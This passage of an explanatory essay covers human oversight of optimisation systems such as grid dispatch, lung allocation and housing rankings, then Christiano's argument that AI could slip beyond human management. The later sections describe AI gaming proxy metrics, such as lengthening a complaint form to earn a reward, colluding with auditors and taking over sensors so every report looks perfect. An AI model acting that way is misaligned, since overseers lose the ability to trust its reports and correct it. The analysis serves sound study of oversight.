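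An example grid has two places, West and East. West uses 100 megawatts (MW) and has a large generator whose power costs $20 per megawatt-hour. East uses 300 MW and has a generator whose power costs $50 per megawatt-hour. Two identical lines connect them, and each can carry 200 MW.

The cheapest plan is to generate all 400 MW in the West and send 300 MW to the East, 150 on each line. This costs 400 × $20 = $8,000 an hour and keeps both lines within their limits. But if one line fails, the other has to carry all 300 MW, which is 100 MW more than its limit. It may then fail as well and black out the East. The dispatch software therefore limits the total flow to 200 MW, the amount one line could carry alone.

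| | Ignoring line failures | Allowing for one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Generated in the West | 400 MW | 300 MW |
| Generated in the East | 0 MW | 100 MW |
| Sent from West to East | 300 MW | 200 MW |
| Cost per hour | $8,000 | $11,000 |
| Price in the West | $20 | $20 |
| Price in the East | $20 | $50 |

The prices differ because the flow of power from West to East has reached its safe limit. Meeting one more megawatt of demand would cost $20 in the West, where the western generator can supply it, and $50 in the East, because no more power can safely come from the West. These costs are called *locational marginal prices*. The $30 difference is the shadow price of the limit, which is the hourly saving from being able to send one more megawatt. A planner can compare it with the cost of a stronger line, and an investor can see that a new power station is worth more in the East. The rule against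 relying on both lines costs $3,000 an hour in this example, and everyone involved can see that figure.

A real grid has far more limits. With 5,000 lines, the software has to account for 5,000 possible line failures, and after each one the other 4,999 lines must still be within their limits. That makes about 25 million conditions. Only a few usually bind at any moment, and operators can find them by looking at where prices diverge.

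Operators can override the software. They can order an expensive generator to run, lower the limit on a line when a wildfire burns near it, or cut off some customers to protect the rest. If no solution satisfies every limit, the software can exceed one at a very high penalty price, so operators still get a usable plan, along with an obvious warning. The earlier video app, by contrast, would have had nothing to show if its guardrail had been set too high.

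Power grids are tightly coupled, and Perrow's theory predicts accidents in such systems. In August 2003 alarm software failed in an Ohio control room, and operators didn't realise it had failed for more than an hour, while lines went out of service. The resulting blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint inquiry by the two countries found untrimmed trees, poor training and inadequate monitoring among the causes. Congress then made reliability standards compulsory. Traders can also game electricity markets. In California in 2000 and 2001, Enron's traders submitted schedules that made lines appear congested, then collected payments for relieving the congestion. Most American grid markets now have independent monitors who look for such schemes.

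### Ranking patients for donated lungs

Patients and hospitals are less predictable than power lines, whose physics doesn't change when operators publish a price. Even so, the United States has allocated donated lungs by a public weighted sum since March 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules. Its older system sorted candidates into groups, such as those with an identical blood type within 250 nautical miles of the donor, and ranked people by a medical score within each group (OPTN, 2023). A very sick patient 251 nautical miles away could therefore rank below a healthier one at 249. The new system, called *continuous distribution*, gives each candidate one score for each organ offered.

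People chose the weights in several steps. OPTN asked patients, clinicians and members of the public to compare the goals two at a time. Valapour and colleagues compared possible versions of the score with the existing system, and a team that included Bertsimas built software for exploring the trade-offs. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the original weights and a later revision.

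| Part of the score | Original weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant over one year | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after a transplant over five years | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology that makes a match harder (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15% | 14.2% |
| Priority for children and past living donors | 25% | 23.6% |
| Ease of getting the organ to the patient | 10% | 15% |

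*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of the new system, found that access appeared to improve for short patients, women and some patients whose antibodies rule out many donors. A member of OPTN's lung committee also credited the system with a lower death rate on the waiting list (OPTN, 2025). The supply of donor lungs also grew substantially, according to the OPTN/SRTR annual data report for 2024, which may explain some of the improvement.

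Monitoring also exposed problems. Patients with blood type O can only receive organs from type O donors, while other patients can receive those organs too. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* describes a change to the scale for blood type in September 2023, just over six months after the launch. At the two-year review, about 14.5% of type O donors' lungs were still going to patients with other blood types. OPTN (2025) also records that patients in one diagnosis group were more likely to die or become too sick for a transplant, even after doctors had won them extra points. Committee members took this as a sign that the score might measure urgency badly for that group.

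A different problem led to the revised weights. The organisations that collect organs are supposed to offer them in order of score, but they sometimes skip down the list, for example when they fear an organ will go to waste. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that this had become more common since the new score began. OPTN's board asked its lung committee for a proposal within weeks.

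The committee looked at simulations of three new scales for distance. Under the existing scale, the first 25 candidates on a typical list were spread across 16 hospitals, according to OPTN's summary of the meeting.

| Points for distance | Weight on ease of placement | Hospitals among the first 25 candidates | Effect on waiting-list deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to half between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | 14 | Stable |
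| Fall to a quarter over the same range | 15% | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| Full for the first 100 miles, then fall to a quarter | 10% | 15 | Start to rise |

All three options cut the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles, but one committee member doubted that they addressed the cause of the delays. Hospitals get an hour to answer the first notice and then half an hour for each candidate, so working through 20 candidates can take 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11 hours, even if the hospitals are close together. Members pointed out that skipping had already declined in the previous two months. Twelve voted to leave the weights alone and keep monitoring. When the deputy chair asked for a fallback, nine chose the second option and three abstained.

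The board adopted the fallback as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN (2025). The change can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose a patient far from the donor has 2 of the 10 placement points and 48 points for everything else, a total of 50. A patient nearby has 7 and 42, a total of 49. The revision multiplies placement points by 1.5 and all the others by 85/90, so placement counts for about 59% more than it did relative to the other goals. If each distance still earns the same share of the placement points, the distant patient now has 3 + 45.3 = 48.3 and the nearby patient has 10.5 + 39.7 = 50.2.

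Patients' groups and some transplant centres fought the change. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) argues that the board overrode its own experts, skipped advance public comment and replaced thorough modelling with a "fix it later" approach. HRSA's representative had told the committee that results would be available in about two months. A representative of the national transplant registry warned that deaths on the waiting list are too rare to show a change that quickly, and that patients might get sicker before the death rate moved. The board had changed the weights before it had the tools to judge the result. In June 2026 staff were still building reports that would show skipped offers for each organ separately (OPTN, 2026).

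This dispute was about how much risk to accept and who should decide. Nobody said the score was too complicated to understand. Both sides could see the weights and argue from the same simulations, and a patient could work out how many points the revision had taken away.

### What the managed systems have in common

| System | Difficulty of the calculation | Main cause of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Very low | Officials kept using a rule they had been warned about |
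| Southwest | High | Software and crew records fell behind events |
| Boston start times | High | Families rejected the distribution of costs |
| Grid dispatch | Very high | Rare breakdowns in monitoring and maintenance |
| Lung allocation | Moderate | Staff skipped the list, and the remedy was disputed |

Harder calculations do not reliably lead to worse outcomes. The simplest system did the most lasting harm, and the one with the most constraints usually works. Only Southwest lost control mainly because it had too much to handle, and it regained control within days by running fewer flights.

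Grid dispatch and lung allocation have measurable goals that change little from year to year. Grid operators know the physics, and a patient's blood type doesn't change in response to a score, so people can simulate changes to both systems with some confidence before anyone is exposed to them. The numbers that settle the trade-offs are public, and a named body is responsible for them. Trained people can also override the software, although in lung allocation they did so often enough to weaken the system.

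These features aren't enough by themselves. Boston had good simulations and an accountable school committee, and Southwest had trained schedulers. Grid operators are also required to pay for spare capacity every hour in case a line fails, and Southwest had no such rule. Robodebt formally had an accountable owner, but its ministers and officials didn't act on evidence that the scheme was wrong.

A social platform could adopt some of these practices fairly easily. Engineers could keep a list of extreme cases and test every change against it, as grid operators do with line failures. Testing a post that scored a billion points would have exposed Facebook's ineffective demotions before launch. Managers could also record the shadow price of each guardrail, so that a decision to accept lower accuracy to protect engagement would be recorded with a figure and the name of the person who made it. They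 could check results for small groups of users as well as the average, as OPTN does for each blood type.

Publishing the weights is riskier for a platform than for OPTN, because a publisher can rewrite a headline to attract replies, while a patient can't change height to gain points. X has published its weights anyway, and outsiders have used them to correct its managers' claims. But X's weights are less informative than OPTN's, because they multiply the predictions of a model that outsiders can't examine.

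The hardest features to copy are the stable goals and predictable behaviour. People disagree about what a good feed is, and billions of users and publishers react to every change. Simulation can replay old behaviour but can't show how publishers will adapt. A platform therefore needs faster feedback and easier reversal than a transplant network. OPTN's emergency change expires after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it following public comment. A similar rule at Facebook would have forced managers to defend the angry reaction's extra weight every year.

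## Can human reviewers correct decisions whose trade-offs they cannot follow?

Grid operators and transplant doctors can override their software, and they usually know enough about power lines or patients to tell when they should. Other reviewers see only the result of a calculation that combined several goals, and have to decide whether to accept it.

Suppose a city housing office ranks families for each vacant flat by this invented formula:

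score = 10 × medical need + 5 × overcrowding + years on the waiting list

Family P rates 4 for medical need and 2 for overcrowding and has waited two years, so it should score 40 + 10 + 2 = 52. Family Q rates 1 for medical need and 2 for overcrowding and has waited nine years, so it should score 10 + 10 + 9 = 29. But a programmer has entered the waiting times in months. P now scores 40 + 10 + 24 = 74, and Q scores 10 + 10 + 108 = 128. The reviewer sees an overcrowded family with a nine-year wait at the top of the list and approves it.

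The office could organise human oversight in four ways.

| Form of review | What the reviewer needs | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every decision | Time to compare the winner with other families on every criterion | Probably not, because Q looks deserving |
| Handling exceptions | A way to pick out the right cases, and facts that the software lacks | Only if P complains and someone recalculates the scores |
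| Auditing a sample | An independent way to work out the right answer | Yes, if the auditor recalculates scores from the written policy |
| Power to stop the system | Figures on overall results, authority to act, and another way to allocate flats in the meantime | Yes, if someone notices how few flats go to families with medical needs |

Having a reviewer approve every decision works badly here, even though it sounds like the strictest option. The reviewer checks whether Q is a reasonable choice, and it is. The fault appears only when someone compares Q with P under the intended weights, or looks at who received flats over a whole year. With eight criteria and 500 families on the list, nobody could make that comparison by eye.

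### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in factories and aircraft cockpits, where computers did the routine work and people stood by to take over. Operators who only watch a machine gradually lose their skills through lack of practice, but they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors never had that experience. A company like Meituan, whose dispatchers once assigned orders themselves, will eventually have staff who have never assigned one.

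Watching is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's argument applies to optimisation systems mainly because a computer can weigh more dimensions than a person. It can also decide faster and apply more exact criteria, so an operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions seem "acceptable". But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how the operator should judge that, and Bainbridge calls the task impossible.

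This argument goes too far for constraints, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. An airline scheduler can confirm that every crew gets 9.5 hours of rest without being able to find the cheapest schedule. The argument is much stronger for trade-offs, because no quick check can show that a schedule is the cheapest, or that one family deserves a flat more than another.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow, even if these are less efficient. Google made roughly this choice with its hand-crafted signals. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise on real faults.

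### What happens when people check a machine

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, but researchers have since run many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

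The combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding the AI improved people's results by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding people worsened the AI's results by 0.54 when the AI was better. Both patterns appeared in one study, in two tasks with the same interface and equally accurate AI.

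| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers of optimisation software are poorly placed to judge when to trust it, because companies mostly use it for calculations it does better than people. However, the results varied widely between experiments, and a study that scores accuracy doesn't measure other benefits of review, such as giving people someone to appeal to.

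*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the management of workers. It compared human managers, algorithmic management, and algorithmic management with a human overseer. The preliminary findings are that oversight can improve decisions and increase workers' trust. This is encouraging, but a preliminary result can't outweigh the pattern in 106 experiments.

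Part of the trouble is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested it on medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert followed the AI's advice and moved their estimate across an important threshold of 25%. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. The harmful changes make up about 7% of all assessments, but the rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

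Reviewers also find some errors much harder to spot than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted several kinds of error. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for which figures count.

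A badly chosen weight is more like a misunderstood rule than a confused digit, so the 31% is the more worrying figure for reviewers of trade-offs. A low recognition rate also means that audits need larger samples. If one decision in 200 is faulty, an auditor who recognises every faulty decision needs a random sample of about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding one, while an auditor who recognises 31% of them needs about 1,900.

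Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth. They were no more accurate than the rest, though the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. When participants had to supply the right value for each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy hardly changed. Participants who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate.

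Professionals may be less prone to automation bias when doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Most of the nine used online workers, or experts doing unfamiliar tasks. In the studies where experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

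Some reviewers often override software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that several other studies also found frequent overrides. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm, but other departures from it may have reflected racial bias, so a high override rate does not prove that the review is good.

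### Does it help to show reviewers more?

An obvious remedy is to show reviewers the criteria and weights. Experiments rarely vary how many criteria people see, but *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series that did, with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a weighted-sum model. The model used either two criteria or eight. Some participants could see the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in people's answers came from the presentation.

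People who saw two criteria and their weights were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at following it when it was right. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. In an unplanned analysis, those who saw all eight criteria with their weights made the least accurate price estimates for ordinary apartments.

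The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared. Having people write down their own estimate before seeing the model also seemed to help.

At the housing office, one well-chosen warning might therefore help a reviewer more than a full table of weights. Family Q gets 108 of its 128 points (84%) from waiting time, although the intended share was 9 of 29 (31%). A warning that one criterion supplied most of the score would direct the reviewer to the fault.

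These experiments are a limited guide to larger systems. The participants were not professionals, and eight criteria is far fewer than many ranking systems use. Answers could also be checked against an apartment's real price, but nobody can look up the right balance between watch time and satisfaction.

Written explanations have a mixed record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference on average. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, in one study using visual puzzles, adding an explanation to the AI's answer made people more confident but no more accurate. On questions from the American law school admission test, however, explanations written by a language model helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This may be because a reader can check a verbal argument step by step. An explanation of a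 weighted sum can show how many points each criterion contributed, but the reader still has to judge whether those amounts are appropriate.

Giving people more AI advisers isn't a dependable remedy either. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) varied the number of advisers and how much they agreed. Agreement strongly influenced how much people relied on the advisers, which is a problem if the advisers all share the same fault. The paper recommends keeping the panel small enough for people to weigh the different opinions.

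### When reviewers add something

The best evidence that people can improve on software comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases at an American agency. Teams of about five social workers had minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years.

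Giving workers access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21% without increasing the total number of investigations. The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score made it easier to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation and what had changed at home. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

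Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done on its own. They could not test this directly because letting software decide by itself was legally and practically impossible. A plausible explanation is that the workers had information the algorithm lacked and could consider whether an investigation would help a child, while the algorithm predicted only how much danger the child was in.

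The software gave these social workers one prediction, and they combined it with everything else they knew. The housing office's software instead combines the goals itself and leaves a reviewer to approve the result. Where there is time, an organisation can avoid many of the difficulties of review by having software supply the predictions and people decide the trade-offs.

University advisers also seem to use facts that software doesn't have. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a programme at Georgia State University where software flagged students at risk of dropping out. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the students and recorded what they did. In about two in three of their interventions, the advisers plausibly used information unavailable to an algorithm, such as money troubles or a change of career plans, to target the right students. The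 statistical test can rule out expertise but can't prove it. The programme raised graduation rates at Georgia State, but none of the other ten institutions in the trial showed a significant benefit, so good advising may be hard to reproduce.

In business, some human interventions are worth much more than others. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran field experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer whose staff could intervene in an algorithm's decisions about individual products. Blocking these interventions increased profits on average. Most of the harm came from interventions that a model had predicted would turn out badly, and it shrank as the predicted quality rose. The company could therefore block the least promising interventions and keep the rest. The researchers measured success by profit, though, so an intervention that protects customers at the company's expense would count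 as bad.

A good reviewer contributes something the software lacks. For example, a worker may know that the opening shift involves tasks missing from the scheduling software (Enriquez and Anttila, 2025, *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management*). Reviewers can also help by making different mistakes from the software. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that combined people and AI were the most accurate because their errors tended to cancel out. That benefit depends on people forming their own opinion, because a reviewer who starts from the software's answer is likely to repeat its errors.

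### Does weak oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, argues that ineffective human review is worse than no review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and finds that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect. It also finds that the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate, because agencies and vendors can present the reviewer as a safeguard, then blame the reviewer if something goes wrong.

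An online experiment gives this argument some support. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another participant. Oxford Law Blogs' summary, *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), reports that 66% preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate person when they could not change the answer. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in the result. Yet they adjusted the algorithm's recommendations less often than nearly identical ones from a person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that they were also less likely to step in when a recommendation was at its least accurate.

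Defenders of oversight reply that most review is badly organised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to improve it. Reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the software's, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Managers can limit the workload and audit a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. The experiments with apartment prices support judging first, and the child protection trial shows what trained people with real discretion can do.

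These measures take time, which the software was meant to save. If a housing officer takes 20 minutes to assess a family unaided, assessing 1,000 families takes about 333 hours, while assessing a random sample of 50 takes about 17. Independent judgement is therefore more practical for audits than for approving every decision.

Green leaves open the possibility that human review can work. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its reviewers can do their job, before the public and its representatives approve the plan. Defenders of human review should readily accept this, since they believe good review can pass such a test. His proposal would also let people see the weights before anyone receives a decision based on them.

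### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret results, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

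The law therefore includes much of what defenders of oversight recommend. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for each case and doesn't require evidence that reviewers catch errors, so Green's objection still applies. The act might not apply to the housing office at all, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A plain weighted sum can do as much damage as a learned model, as Robodebt's averaging rule showed.

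Article 14 does not apply yet, so nobody has enforced it. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act, which include recruitment, managing workers and deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because technical standards were late, and by October only one had appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mainly delayed the act and left its substance almost unchanged. Green's work suggests that the act may demand the wrong thing of high-risk systems, which is a different objection from Raposo's that it demands too much.

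The Digital Services Act covers social media ranking, which is not on the high-risk list. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. All but the smallest platforms must state the main parameters of their recommendations and why some matter more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. At least once a year, they must assess whether their design, including their ranking, creates risks to things such as elections, children or fundamental rights. They must reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit.

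The European Commission can fine these companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In its first decision of this kind, in December 2025, it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern the weights in X's ranking. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to the risks of the platform's recommendations, including the move to a system based on Grok. The following month it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design, including its personalised recommendations, was addictive and broke the law.

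Article 14 is mostly about whether someone can understand, reject or reverse individual results. The Digital Services Act also protects people in individual cases, since a platform can't leave complaints about removed or demoted posts entirely to software. But its duties on systemic risk cover how a company designs its ranking, including the choice of objectives.

For systems with many weighted goals, reviewing the choice of objectives can usually achieve more than reviewing individual decisions. If the housing office allocates 1,000 flats and its reviewers overrule 5% of the decisions, they can correct at most 50. Someone who compares the year's results with the policy can find the error in the waiting times and correct all future decisions. Reviewing objectives also suits people better, because it depends on judging what matters and doesn't require them to calculate better than a computer.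 However, the Digital Services Act still relies heavily on companies to assess themselves, and a long risk report can legitimise a bad ranking in the same way that a token reviewer can legitimise a bad decision.

Correct weights would not help a family whose medical records the office had mixed up with someone else's. That family needs a person who will look at its case and has the power to change the result before the flat goes to someone else.

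## Will more capable AI put these systems beyond human management?

People can review a system's objectives only while they can tell whether those objectives serve their purpose. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that people could gradually lose this ability as AI improves, even if every system does what its metrics reward.

His argument starts from the premise that software needs a quick measure of success to learn by trial and error. It can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. It can't learn this way to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether it succeeded.

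1. AI improves faster at goals that people can measure quickly than at goals they can't.
2. Organisations therefore give AI proxy metrics, and the harder it optimises them, the further they drift from what people care about.
3. For a while, people notice the problems and fix them with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions.
4. As the systems grow more complex, the fixing becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand it over to software that also works by trial and error.
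5. That software pursues something measurable too, so the original problem returns one level up.
6. Competition and dependence on the systems keep people from going back.

Suppose a video platform ranks by watch time. Staff notice that clickbait does well, so they add a survey score and a guardrail on complaints. Years later, AI agents make thousands of changes a week, and the company uses another AI to look for harmful ones. The company rewards this second AI when few complaints arrive over the next three months. The AI could earn the reward by removing harmful changes, or by making the complaint form longer so that fewer people complete it.

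In 2021 Christiano published a short story about such a future, in which people handle the early problems well. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a good quarter, so its owners start imposing penalties for any figure that a later audit corrects. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and developers train later advisers to avoid anything that people would eventually recognise as fraud. Each repair works but adds more sensors, audits and rules, which AI increasingly designs and runs.

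Eventually chief executives do little except decide what to delegate. They can still talk fluently about their companies, but only because AI assistants supply the talking points. When someone reports a danger, sceptical AI auditors always find a problem they can't demonstrate, and others always find nothing. In the end the machines take over the sensors, so every report looks perfect.

Christiano wrote that he expected a better outcome than the story's, although he also expected society to handle AI less competently. In the discussion under the 2019 post, he said his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. He is now more worried about the near term. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

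### What existing systems can tell us

Each step of the argument has a different amount of evidence behind it.

| Claim | Evidence from existing systems | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI is better at goals that people can measure quickly | YouTube's automatic tuning needs metrics that it can compute for a single video | Whether future AI will have the same weakness |
| Proxies drift from their purpose | Facebook's "meaningful" interactions rewarded angry arguments | How far they drift before someone acts |
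| People can fix the problems for a while | Facebook, X and the US transplant network all changed weights that caused trouble | How long this lasts |
| Fixing becomes too hard for people | Facebook took about five months to fix its 2021 ranking fault | Whether any fault will stay beyond people who have time, authority and good tools |
| Delegated fixing has the same weakness | NetEase's automatic check could mistake lucky scores for improvements | Whether this happens when AI judges what counts as harm |
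| People can't go back | Facebook refused a fix that would have reduced its main metric | Whether refusal turns into inability |

The first claim may apply only to current AI methods. Tobias Baumann pointed out under the post that human organisations also pursue what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness. He was describing techniques that try many things and do more of what works, which is a fair description of the agents that now redesign ranking models at YouTube and NetEase.

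Proxies might also work better than he fears. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, suggested that human values could be a combination of easily measured goals and a complex model of the world. If so, a good enough set of proxies could represent most of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies when the set leaves something out, so the two views differ over how complete the set can become.

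The argument depends most on the claim that fixing will become too hard, which also has the least evidence. YouTube's engineers handed a search over to agents, but they still chose the metrics that defined success. None of the platforms discussed earlier had to let software decide what counts as a fault because no employee could. Donald Hobson, another commenter, expected people to keep up for longer than Christiano expected. In one of his examples, software told to reduce crime makes the crime report form longer, and people soon realise what it is doing. Many rounds of such failures and repairs would pass before the software found a trick that nobody noticed, and each public failure would make people slower to trust the next system.

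*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes five ways people could become unable to go back. Competitors who keep using AI would overtake anyone who stops. Companies that profit would lobby against limits. People would disagree about whether anything was wrong, because most metrics would be rising. Society might come to depend on the systems, and the systems themselves might resist changes. One of Clarke's historical comparisons is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them. Trade with the British made the Māori better off at first, but they later lost much of their control over their future.

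In most recorded cases so far, people could go back to an earlier arrangement, though they sometimes chose not to. Boston withdrew its school timetable within weeks, and Facebook reduced the amount of news in its feed once its leaders wanted to. Google's move towards less readable signals is a small example of the competitive pressure Clarke describes.

### Can AI help people keep up?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Christiano that the argument assumes human reasoning will stay as powerful as it is now. People could use AI to reason better, and Shah thought they would do so without special effort because that is the natural way to use a powerful AI. Carl Shulman went further, arguing that the halfway stage is unstable. In his view, people whose AI mostly does what they want will use it to build better AI and to undo harms such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks, while people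 who have lost the power to do that will soon lose the rest of their control.

The child protection trial suggests that software can improve people's judgement on complicated cases. But in Christiano's 2021 story, people have excellent AI tutors and are better educated than ever, and they still fall behind because the automated economy changes much faster than they can learn.

The answer therefore depends on whether people's ability to explain the systems grows faster than the amount they have to explain. Suppose a team can diagnose 80 faults a month in a system that produces 60. AI assistance triples the team's capacity to 240, but it also lets the company make so many more changes that the system now produces 300 faults a month. The backlog then grows by 60 a month. A company can prevent this by limiting changes to the number its staff can diagnose, as Southwest regained control of its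 crews by flying less. However, the system would then improve more slowly, which the company may be unwilling to accept if its rivals don't limit their own changes.

People who get help from an AI also have to decide whether to believe it. The commenter SoerenMind noted that an AI which only partly shares people's goals may aim at the wrong thing when they ask it for help. Its help is still useful if people can check its solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway. Shah's reply is therefore much stronger if checking an answer is easier than producing it.

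### Is checking easier than producing?

For well-defined problems it often is. In the earlier example of a grid with two regions, the software's plan cost $11,000 an hour, and anyone can confirm that no cheaper plan is safe. Each of the 400 MW costs at least $20 an hour, for a total of at least $8,000. The East uses 300 MW and can safely receive only 200, so it must generate at least 100 MW itself, which adds at least $30 per MW, or $3,000. As long as the problem is linear, the same kind of proof works for a grid with millions of conditions. The software supplies the shadow prices, and a short separate program checks them without repeating the search. Airline schedules rarely allow such a short proof, because crews have to be assigned in whole numbers.

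AI may also be able to identify which parts of a large problem matter. Bart Selman (2017), a computer scientist, noted that people can often understand automated reasoning about millions of variables through a few dozen key ones, called backdoor variables, which the machine can point out. Selman saw this as grounds for hope about understanding more advanced AI, but limited the claim to automated reasoning. A manager could use such a list to follow why the software reached its answer, but not to compare that answer with every alternative, because even 30 variables with two possible values each have about a billion combinations.

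These checks show whether an answer solves the problem that someone wrote down, but not whether it was the right problem. The grid proof, for example, doesn't show whether $50 power from the East causes pollution that the objective leaves out.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines judgements of that sort. It considers plans to have AI agents do the research that shows whether the next AI is safe. Much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The paper argues that AI's mistakes on such tasks will be harder to find than human mistakes, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

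If people reward an AI for work that looks right to them, training removes only the mistakes they notice. AI agents can also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent writing a test for deceptive behaviour might give the file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can read closely, and may one day rely on arguments that people can't follow.

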